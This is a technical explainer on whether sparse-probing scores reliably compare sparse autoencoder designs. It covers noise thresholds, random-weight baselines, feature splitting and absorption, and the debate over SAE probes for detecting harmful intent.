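Researchers use sparse probing to decide whether a new SAE design beats an old one, and the differences they report are often a hundredth or less in accuracy. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin tested whether the scores are consistent and accurate enough for such comparisons. He repeated each test on the same SAE to measure how much the score varied, trained SAEs of different designs to see whether the scores could distinguish them, and scored SAEs trained on artificial data, where he knew the right answer. The audit covered six of SAEBench's evaluations, including both sparse probing tests. He rated sae-probes the most reliable of the six and advised researchers to stop using two others, which measure how deleting latents affects a probe.

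### Repeating the test on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times on the same public SAE with a new random seed each time, so any spread in the scores was noise from the test. On the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, the standard deviation was 0.009 for SAEBench's original test with one latent and 0.002 for sae-probes with five latents.

He turned these figures into the smallest difference that a researcher should trust after running the test once on each of two SAEs. If one run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$. But five runs give only an estimate, $s$, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. The multiplier 1.96 therefore has to give way to 2.78, the matching value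 from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

This gives a threshold of 0.035 for SAEBench's test at $k=1$ and 0.008 for sae-probes at $k=5$. The noise differs between SAEs, so Chanin advises recomputing the threshold for each SAE. The table gives thresholds for the four SAEs he tested. They are approximate because they are calculated from his standard deviations, which are rounded to a thousandth.

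| SAE | SAEBench, $k=1$ | SAEBench, $k=5$ | sae-probes, $k=1$ | sae-probes, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

sae-probes is much steadier on three of the SAEs, but its advantage nearly vanishes on the Llama SAE. Chanin credits the steadiness to the larger number of tasks and the tuned penalty. The extra tasks can't fully explain it, because going from 35 to 113 equally noisy, independent tasks would cut the noise by a factor of only 1.8.

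Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives $2.27s$ with three runs of each SAE and $1.46s$ with five. (In the text he quotes about $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are lower than the formula gives.) For SAEBench's test at $k=1$ on the 65,000-latent SAE, five runs would lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.013.

More runs don't always settle which SAE is better. On SAEBench's test at $k=1$, the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE averaged 0.756 over five runs and the 65,000-latent one averaged 0.722. Those averages can establish a gap of 0.034, which a single pair of runs couldn't. On the 113 tasks in sae-probes, however, both SAEs averaged 0.763. Running more seeds can't show which set of tasks is the better guide to concepts in general.

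### Telling trained SAEs apart

Rerunning the test with new seeds also doesn't measure the random variation in training an SAE. To estimate that variation, and to see whether SAE design affects the scores at all, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The first group was deliberately varied, with two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs that had L0 values of 50 and 100. He scored each SAE at 28 points in training, then divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the jitter between checkpoints of a single SAE, after removing any smooth trend. A ratio of 1 means that the SAEs differ by no more than the jitter. The ratios were 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, and 4.2 at $k=1$ and 2.8 at $k=10$ for SAEBench's test, so both benchmarks separated these SAEs. Both scores also rose as training went on. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs far better, with a ratio of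 14.2.

The second group was closer to what researchers usually compare. It had four Matryoshka designs that differed only in how many nested sub-dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each design from three random starts and split the variation in each score into three parts.

| Score | Between designs | Between random starts | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
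| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| SAEBench, $k=5$ | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| SAEBench, $k=1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share of score variation between designs exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit exceeded 20%, including sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$. SAEBench's test at $k=1$ was near the bottom. Because each design's average covers three random starts, chance differences in training would alone produce a between-design share of about a third of the random-start share. For SAEBench at $k=1$, this expected share is 24%, well above the observed 5%, so the scores show no detectable effect of design. For sae-probes at $k=1$, the observed share is 27%, compared with an expected share of about 3%.

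Each random start's average covers nine checkpoints, so if checkpoint jitter were the only source of noise, the random-start share would be about a ninth of the checkpoint share, or under 3%. It was 71%, so SAEs with identical designs must have differed persistently in how well their best latents fitted SAEBench's concepts. Rerunning the test on the same SAE can't average out these differences, so a researcher has to train several SAEs of each design, which takes far more compute.

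On SAEBench's test at $k=1$, each of the three random starts gave a different best design. Random picks among four designs would do that three times in eight, so the result isn't extra evidence against the test. It does show that the winner is close to arbitrary for a researcher who trains each design once. Sae-probes had the same problem at $k=16$, though at $k=5$ all three starts gave the same winner.

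Rankings also changed with the number of latents. Chanin compared them by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings from SAEBench's test at $k=1$ and $k=10$ had a correlation of −0.4. Two random rankings of four SAEs have a correlation that low or lower about 38% of the time, so this is better read as a lack of agreement than as a true reversal. Across scores that passed a basic noise filter, the average correlation was 0.44 for the varied group and 0.08 for the similar one.

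### Scores against a known answer

A benchmark score can be stable and distinguish between SAEs while measuring something irrelevant to their quality. Checking whether it does requires SAEs of known quality, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, which have 16,384 known features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents each and covered five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. He measured their quality in two ways.

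The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it by pairing each latent's decoder direction $w_j$ with a different true feature direction $d_i$, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j\cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and all directions have length 1, so a perfect match contributes 1. Suppose latent 1 has similarities of 0.75 with feature A and 0.6 with feature B, and latent 2 has 0.7 with A and 0.1 with B. Matching latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives an average of 0.43. Swapping them gives 0.65, which is the MCC. Because the matching is one-to-one, several latents that copy the same feature can't all count towards the score for that feature.

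The other measure is the F1 score, which compares the inputs on which a latent fires with those on which its best-correlated feature is active. It depends on the encoder, while MCC depends on the decoder.

Chanin then built 92 probing tasks. Some test whether a single feature is firing, and others test for a combination such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or feature 1,037". Some tasks use only the 4,096 most common features, which the SAEs have room to learn. Others use only rarer features, as a negative control, because an SAE's score on features it hasn't learned shouldn't reflect its quality. The table shows the Spearman correlation between probing accuracy and each measure of quality across the 35 SAEs.

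| Task | MCC, $k=1$ | MCC, $k=4$ | MCC, $k=16$ | F1, $k=1$ | F1, $k=4$ | F1, $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Combination of common and rare | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
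| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

On the tasks that matter, SAEs with better directions had higher probing scores, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9. Probing scores correlated less strongly with F1, because F1 penalises a latent for firing too often and sparse probing doesn't. For most designs, F1 fell as L0 rose, while MCC held steady or rose slightly.

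Accuracy can also be too close to its maximum to distinguish SAEs. At $k=16$, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on tasks with one common feature, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Even an SAE with perfect directions could beat them by less than 0.01. Accuracies on real text are lower on average, at around 0.7 to 0.8 with one latent, but the easiest tasks may have the same problem. Balancing the classes is partly responsible, because small differences in false positive rate matter when a concept is rare but barely change accuracy on a balanced task.

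Chanin repeated the exercise with three altered versions of the artificial data, using only five trained SAEs for each. Among the trained SAEs alone, the scores still tracked MCC on common features in two of the three versions. The correlation was zero in the version where features fired half as often, and he attributes this to an irregular relationship between L0 and MCC. The negative control was also less clean when rare features fired more often or varied more in strength. The correlation for one rare feature rose from 0.23 to about 0.7, probably because latents for related common features could substitute for the missing ones, allowing an SAE to score well on a concept for which it has no latent.

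### Shuffled decoders and random encoders

Chanin also deliberately damaged the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. He built a second SAE with random weights and set a single threshold so that about as many latents fired as in the original, roughly 125 per token. The table gives accuracies at $k=5$. They come from a reduced version of the evaluations, so they can be compared with each other but not with the earlier figures.

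| SAE | SAEBench's test | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing accuracy, because a sparse probe reads only the encoder's output. The same SAE's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 on a test that edits latents to change one fact a model reports, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts alone. Probing accuracy therefore does not establish that a latent's direction is right, which matters for steering a model by adding that direction to its activations. This is consistent with the correlation between probing accuracy and MCC, which does depend on the decoder. Ordinary training improves the encoder and decoder together, so among normally trained SAEs a good encoder usually comes with good directions.

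The random SAE is the more worrying control. Guessing scores 0.5, so the random SAE kept about two thirds of the original's advantage over chance. Chanin warns that a casual reader could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE. The test uses held-out texts, so the random SAE's score isn't a fluke of the training labels. Each random latent is a weighted sum of the activation's dimensions with a cut-off, so many latents carry some information about a concept, and the benchmark uses the labels to select the five that carry the most.

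Karvonen and colleagues measured 0.65 for individual dimensions of the residual stream, which is a similar floor, and all their SAEs did significantly better. But if the floor is 0.65 and a typical SAE scores between 0.70 and 0.80 with one latent, the range in which designs can differ is narrow compared with a threshold of 0.035.

### Random baselines for SAE training

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's score depends on learning good latents at all. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and wider ones on Llama-3-8B, alongside three handicapped versions:

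- In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows one-latent accuracy on SAEBench's test for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Where the researchers tried two kinds of random start, the table shows the better result.

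| Model and layer | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, comes from the top row, and the paper concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. That conclusion is too strong for sparse probing, because the trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons at $k=1$ in the paper's own significance tests, and the gaps at layer 19 are considerably larger than the headline one.

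The shuffled-decoder result also makes the frozen encoder the fair baseline, because a sparse probe uses only the encoder and the two decoder baselines keep a trained one. The decoder baselines' good scores are therefore less surprising than they seem. Trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs beat the frozen encoder by 0.05 to 0.12. At layer 12, though, the frozen encoder still kept about 60% of the trained BatchTopK SAE's advantage over guessing, close to what Chanin's random SAE kept.

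Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baselines to chance matches in a large dictionary. They calculate that a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has practically no chance of a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any given feature, so these matches must be weak. It's less clear how much width raises scores. The 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored no higher than the 16,000-latent one on either test, but the two differ in more than width. Scoring random encoders of several widths would measure the effect directly.

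Their results also support Chanin's point about training luck. The fully trained SAEs' one-latent scores had standard deviations of 0.026 to 0.039 across three seeds, presumably training seeds, compared with 0.009 when Chanin changed only the test's seed. Even if the standard deviation were known to be exactly 0.03, two SAEs trained once each would have to differ by more than 0.08 before a researcher could trust the difference. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside every new SAE on the same data, using several seeds, and reporting the gap for each metric separately.

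### What this means for rankings of SAE designs

In SAEBench's comparison, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200. Above that range they no longer led, and the ReLU SAEs mentioned earlier had the highest one-latent scores. These results are for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The smaller model, Pythia-160M, showed quite different patterns on tests that use labelled concepts. The researchers say that sparse probing distinguishes only to a limited extent between designs, widths and sparsities.

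The Matryoshka result is more credible than the ReLU result because it held over a range of L0 values and the same design also matched the true features best on SynthSAEBench. The ReLU result has no such support from true features at those L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to compare designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, partly to avoid mistaking noise for progress.

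A trend across many SAEs is also better evidence than a single gap in scores. Vafaii and colleagues report that their BeFOND design beat every other design they tested on sparse probing. The stronger evidence is that its scores kept rising as the width grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while those of the other designs levelled off. Luck in one training run is unlikely to produce that pattern.

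Even a dependable probing score may not reflect large changes in what an SAE has learned. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. One-latent accuracy on SAEBench's test was broadly the same throughout, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. They also matched each SAE's latents one-to-one with those of the 500-million-token SAE. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Two SAEs with similar probing scores can therefore have very different dictionaries, though a different set of latents isn't necessarily a worse one.

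### The audit covers balanced tasks only

All of Chanin's artificial tasks had equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the real-text scores he audited came from balanced or nearly balanced tasks. His thresholds and correlations therefore don't show how reliable either test is when positives are rare. The thresholds are probably too small for rare positives, which add noise to both the test score and the choice of latents. The scores could agree with true quality more or less closely than on balanced tasks, because rare positives would reveal false alarms that balanced tasks miss but would also make every score less precise. Researchers could measure the noise by running the existing imbalance and scarcity settings of sae-probes with five seeds on the same four SAEs.

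## What a probing score says about concept recovery

An SAE has recovered a concept if one latent, or a few that a person could name, fire when the concept is present and not otherwise. A probing score is only indirect evidence of this, even if it is stable across reruns. Chanin follows the usual interpretation, that high accuracy at small $k$ is a sign that concepts line up with small numbers of latents. But a latent can also score well because it tracks something that accompanies the concept in the test data, or because it tracks the only form of the concept that the test data contains. And a latent can score badly even though it is right almost every time it fires.

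### High scores from correlates and narrow latents

Some of the top latents on the 113 tasks match their concepts. The best latent for basketball players (AUC 0.94) has an automatic description that mentions basketball teams and players. Others detect something correlated with the concept. The best latent for fake news (0.97) seems to respond to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, and the best for spam (0.91) seems to respond to the vocabulary of text messages. Kantamneni and colleagues call these latents "clever". They classify their datasets well, but the fake news latent would presumably miss an invented story about a film star, and the spam latent might miss email spam.

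The living-room latent, which separated English texts almost perfectly but had an AUC of 0.64 on French ones, is an example of a narrow latent. The other seven latents that the mean-difference rule picked for that task changed too:

| Automatic description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
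| Places within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Numbers and dates | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Travel and tourism | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The technical-terms latent was second best in English but slightly worse than guessing in French, so whatever it detected in the English texts did not help it classify the French ones. The laboratory latent scored highest in French, although a language model had ranked its description as the least relevant of the eight. Its lead over the living-room latent is within sampling error, since an AUC near 0.64 on 300 balanced texts has a standard error of about 0.03. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the descriptions are faulty or that the French test set is unusual in some way.

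The descriptions are unstable. The travel latent in this table is also the best latent for clickbait, with an AUC of 0.97. In that case, a different language model described it as responding to events, activities or items in particular settings. Neither description suggests that the latent would detect clickbait.

### Checking what a high-scoring latent responds to

The obvious check is to read texts on which the latent fires, including weak firings, because the strongest ones often look more uniform than the rest. Automatic descriptions are a poor substitute. Researchers usually test a description by having a language model use it to tell texts that activate the latent from random texts. When Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on 200 latents per SAE, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90, and a version whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged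 0.88. Random texts also make the test easy. The description "rooms in a house" will pass for a latent that fires only on living rooms, because random texts rarely mention rooms.

Near-miss negatives show whether a latent is too broad. For "living room", these would include texts about dining rooms and waiting rooms, and sentences that contain "living" and "room" separately. A latent that fires on them responds to more than the phrase.

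Testing whether a latent is too narrow requires positive examples that differ from the training examples, such as translations, paraphrases, misspellings or the same idea in another genre. Kantamneni and colleagues used translations for three of their eight tasks with shifted data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes weakness on shifted data partly to SAE training, which rewards shortcuts. Its masking method substantially improved SAE probes on such data, but probes on raw activations still did better.

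A latent can also fail to fire on some texts that contain the concept it seems to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* without using descriptions of the latents. They collected 15 texts that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten also activated it. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, they tested 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

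Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The quality of the generated texts therefore does not explain the failures. Each latent's sensitivity is a rough estimate because it rests on ten texts, but 82 latents out of 1,347 is too many to be explained by noise alone. The share could be higher among the latents that Tian and colleagues left out. They dropped about 79% of their sample because the latents were too rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

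If all of a latent's examples are in English, the test's generated texts will be too, so in the living-room case a latent for the English phrase alone could get a perfect score.

### Low scores: split concepts

A low score may mean that the SAE has no latent for the concept, or that it has split the concept among several latents (feature splitting).

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a token's first letter as the concept, which has unambiguous labels. They examined hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, two latents corresponded to the concept "starts with L". One fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L".

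Suppose 60% of the positives are lowercase and each latent detects its own case perfectly. A one-latent probe finds 60% of the positives with no false alarms, for an AUC of 0.80. A two-latent probe has an AUC of 1. This SAE gets a mediocre score at $k=1$ even though it has no defect, and for some purposes two latents may be more useful than one.

### Low scores: absorbed concepts

Absorption harms interpretation more, because the latent seems to track the whole concept but has gaps that nobody would predict. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, whenever the word "short" appears, so does a word that starts with S.

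Suppose the model uses the direction $(1,0)$ for "starts with S" and $(0,1)$ for the word "short". The activation for "short" is then $(1,1)$, and other S words, ignoring their own features, give $(1,0)$. The absorption happens as follows:

1. An SAE with one clean latent per feature rebuilds $(1,1)$ by firing both latents at 1. The reconstruction error is zero and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.
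2. Training can instead turn the "short" latent's decoder direction towards $(0.71, 0.71)$, so that it also carries the S direction. This latent alone, firing at 1.41, rebuilds $(1,1)$ exactly. The penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$.
3. The S latent must then stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much S. Encoder weights of $(1,-1)$ achieve this, because they give 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".
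4. The loss on every other input stays the same, so training favours this arrangement at any positive $\lambda$.

The S latent fires on words that start with S, except the word "short". Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial features and found this pattern when one feature fired only when another did. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly.

They found the same thing in a real SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

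They then zeroed latents one at a time and measured the effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S component from that latent, zeroing it had little effect, so the model had been relying on that component to name the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. This may be one reason the wider of their two Gemma Scope SAEs scored lower on SAEBench's test. The gap shrank from 0.034 with one latent to 0.019 with five, as expected if extra latents recover part of what the main latent misses. Karvonen and colleagues extended the absorption measure to cover partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best on the extended version, as they did on sparse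 probing at the usual sparsity levels.

### Precise latents that balanced tests mark down

Splitting and absorption both leave latents that have high precision but miss many positives. In the artificial example, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The general latent doesn't fire when the specific feature is present, so it fires on 20 of every 25 positives and on no negatives. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8, and its AUC is 0.90.

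Real concepts can lose far more. In the earlier comparison, latent A found only 30% of the positives and scored well below the less precise latent B on AUC and balanced accuracy. If A cleanly captures part of the concept and B is only loosely correlated with it, a balanced test ranks B higher.

Chanin and colleagues found that sparser SAEs, which have a lower L0, tended to learn first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to learn latents with low precision and high recall. Their classes were unbalanced, since the average letter starts only one in 26 of the tokens that begin with a letter, so false positives lowered precision far more than they would on a balanced test. Comparing the one-latent scores of SAEs with different L0 values on balanced tasks therefore favours the less precise latents.

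### Concepts the model represents elsewhere, or not at all

A low score may also have nothing to do with the SAE. The model may represent the concept at a layer or token that the probe doesn't read. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, attention has moved information about a word's first letter to the final token of the prompt by about layer 17, and zeroing latents on the word itself has little effect after that. The model may also lack the concept entirely, because the label reflects a human convention that is of little use for predicting text.

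### Reading the score across $k$

Comparing the one-latent score with scores for more latents and for dense probes helps separate these cases. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this comparison on the 113 tasks, using probes on one, two and five latents, all the latents, the SAE's reconstruction, and the raw activation.

The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents, so any linear probe on it is also a linear probe on the latents:

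$$w\cdot\hat{x} + b = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} w)\cdot z + b'$$

With enough training data, a probe on all the latents should do at least as well as one on the reconstruction. If it does worse, the likely cause is overfitting, because it has thousands more weights to fit.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One latent nearly matches the dense probe | A latent tracks the concept or a close correlate | Near-miss negatives and shifted positives |
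| The score jumps at a small $k$, then levels off | The SAE has split the concept, or the concept combines a few features | Whether the chosen latents fire on the same texts |
| The score rises slowly over dozens of latents | Absorption into many latents, a diffuse concept, or many weak correlates | The same curve for an SAE with random weights |
| Few latents do badly, but the reconstruction matches the raw activation | The SAE kept the information without giving the concept its own latents | Other widths and L0 values |
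| The reconstruction does worse than the raw activation | The SAE discarded part of the concept | An SAE with a higher L0, or one fine-tuned on similar text |
| The dense probe on raw activations also does badly | The model may not represent the concept there, or the labels may be wrong | Other layers and tokens, and the labels |

Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by adding latents to the probe one at a time and counting a split whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 jumped when they added a second latent, while for N it barely changed. The threshold suits a clean task like spelling, but on noisy text data, a gain of 0.03 on one task could easily be due to chance.

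A jump can also come from a concept that combines several features, such as the "living female soccer player" that Gurnee and colleagues imagined. Latents for "female" and "soccer" would fire together on the positives, and each would also fire alone on many negatives. By contrast, the two latents for L fire on different tokens, and either one is enough to identify a positive.

A score that rises slowly as latents are added is harder to interpret. Chanin's SAE with random weights reached about 0.745 with five latents on both benchmarks, so a probe can score well above chance by combining a few weak correlates. If absorption is the cause of the slow rise, the added latents should be specific, such as latents for single words, and should fire on positives that the main latent misses.

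*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* used the full comparison to test a new training method on Pythia-160M. The new SAE and an ordinary one had almost the same reconstruction error and L0. Probes on all the latents and on the reconstructions performed about equally well for both, so the two SAEs kept similar amounts of information. With five latents, the new SAE's AUC was 0.004 lower (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007), and it had no advantage with one or two. The new method therefore did not gather concepts into fewer latents. The interval comes from resampling 60 families of related tasks, so it accounts for the overlap between tasks but not for variation between training runs, because there was only one SAE of each kind.

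### Does a weak SAE probe mean that the SAE missed the concept?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a dense probe for harmful intent transferred almost perfectly to unfamiliar requests, while sparse SAE probes did not. They drew the broad conclusion that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for an important task, although a simple probe can find a useful direction for it. The dense probe's success shows that the information was in the activations. The team expected a few latents to be enough for the task if an SAE had divided those activations into a complete set of clear concepts.

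Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with a human-understandable latent for everything in the activations, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If that hypothesis is false, that is disappointing for interpretability in general and not a defect of SAEs.

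An SAE that recovers every concept could still score badly with sparse probes. Suppose 200 independent concepts contribute equally to harmful intent, the SAE has a clean latent for each, and a request counts as harmful when the concepts' total is above average. If the total follows a bell curve, a probe on 20 of the latents has an AUC of about 0.64 and a probe on 100 has 0.83, while a dense probe can compute the total and reach 1.

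The real experiment differed from this on ordinary test data, where about 20 latents were nearly enough. Marks's argument can explain the result only if a few latents could replace the others on the training jailbreaks but not on the new ones. That is possible, and Smith and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar concession about their own tasks.

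Nanda replied that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, the successes seemed niche, and flaws such as absorption and low sensitivity kept appearing. He would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the dense probe, but he said "a gap implies failure to find the right concepts". He did not think it mattered much whether the SAEs were bad or harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts, because if people want to detect harmful intent and SAEs don't help, that counts against SAEs as a practical tool.

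Marks agrees that poor reconstruction and unclear latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically, if they had expected better. But he thinks that when a plain classifier beats an SAE, the task usually needed interpretability less than people had supposed. He counts a dense probe as a plain classifier unless someone also studies its direction.

A perfect SAE has no reconstruction error, so a dense probe on its reconstruction would do exactly as well as one on the raw activation, however many concepts harmful intent involves. When DeepMind tested the public SAEs on the unfamiliar requests, the probe on the reconstruction had an AUC 0.048 lower than the probe on the raw activation. Marks's argument can't explain that loss, which shows that these SAEs discarded relevant information. His argument does apply to the further gap between the probe on the reconstruction and a probe on a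 few latents, so that gap is weak evidence about whether the latents match the model's concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues provide some evidence that a perfect dictionary would help. They built artificial activations from known concepts, trained on examples in which concepts 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, could be active together, and tested on the unseen pairing of 1 and 3. Linear probes that were perfect in training failed on the new pairing, and so did SAEs. A method that was given the true directions and searched for the best sparse code for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly. But the label in their example is a single concept, which is the case most favourable to a sparse probe. Harmful intent may not be a single concept, and DeepMind's dense probe generalised well, while the linear probes here did not.

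A reader of DeepMind's post raised another possibility, that the SAE had learned the model's own concept of harm. In the reader's example, a latent for that concept has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. A sparse probe using this latent could score worse on the benchmark's labels even though the latent described the model more accurately. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a better test of whether the latent represents a concept the model uses, but it would not help someone who needs the benchmark's definition.

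Marks proposed a different test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. His example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography and has picked up gender as a shortcut. A person can find the gender latents and remove their influence without any data that separates gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that this example is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

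Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this test when they pruned the living-room probe to the latent with the most relevant description. The gain on the French texts was small compared with the drop of about 0.36 in that latent's AUC from English to French.
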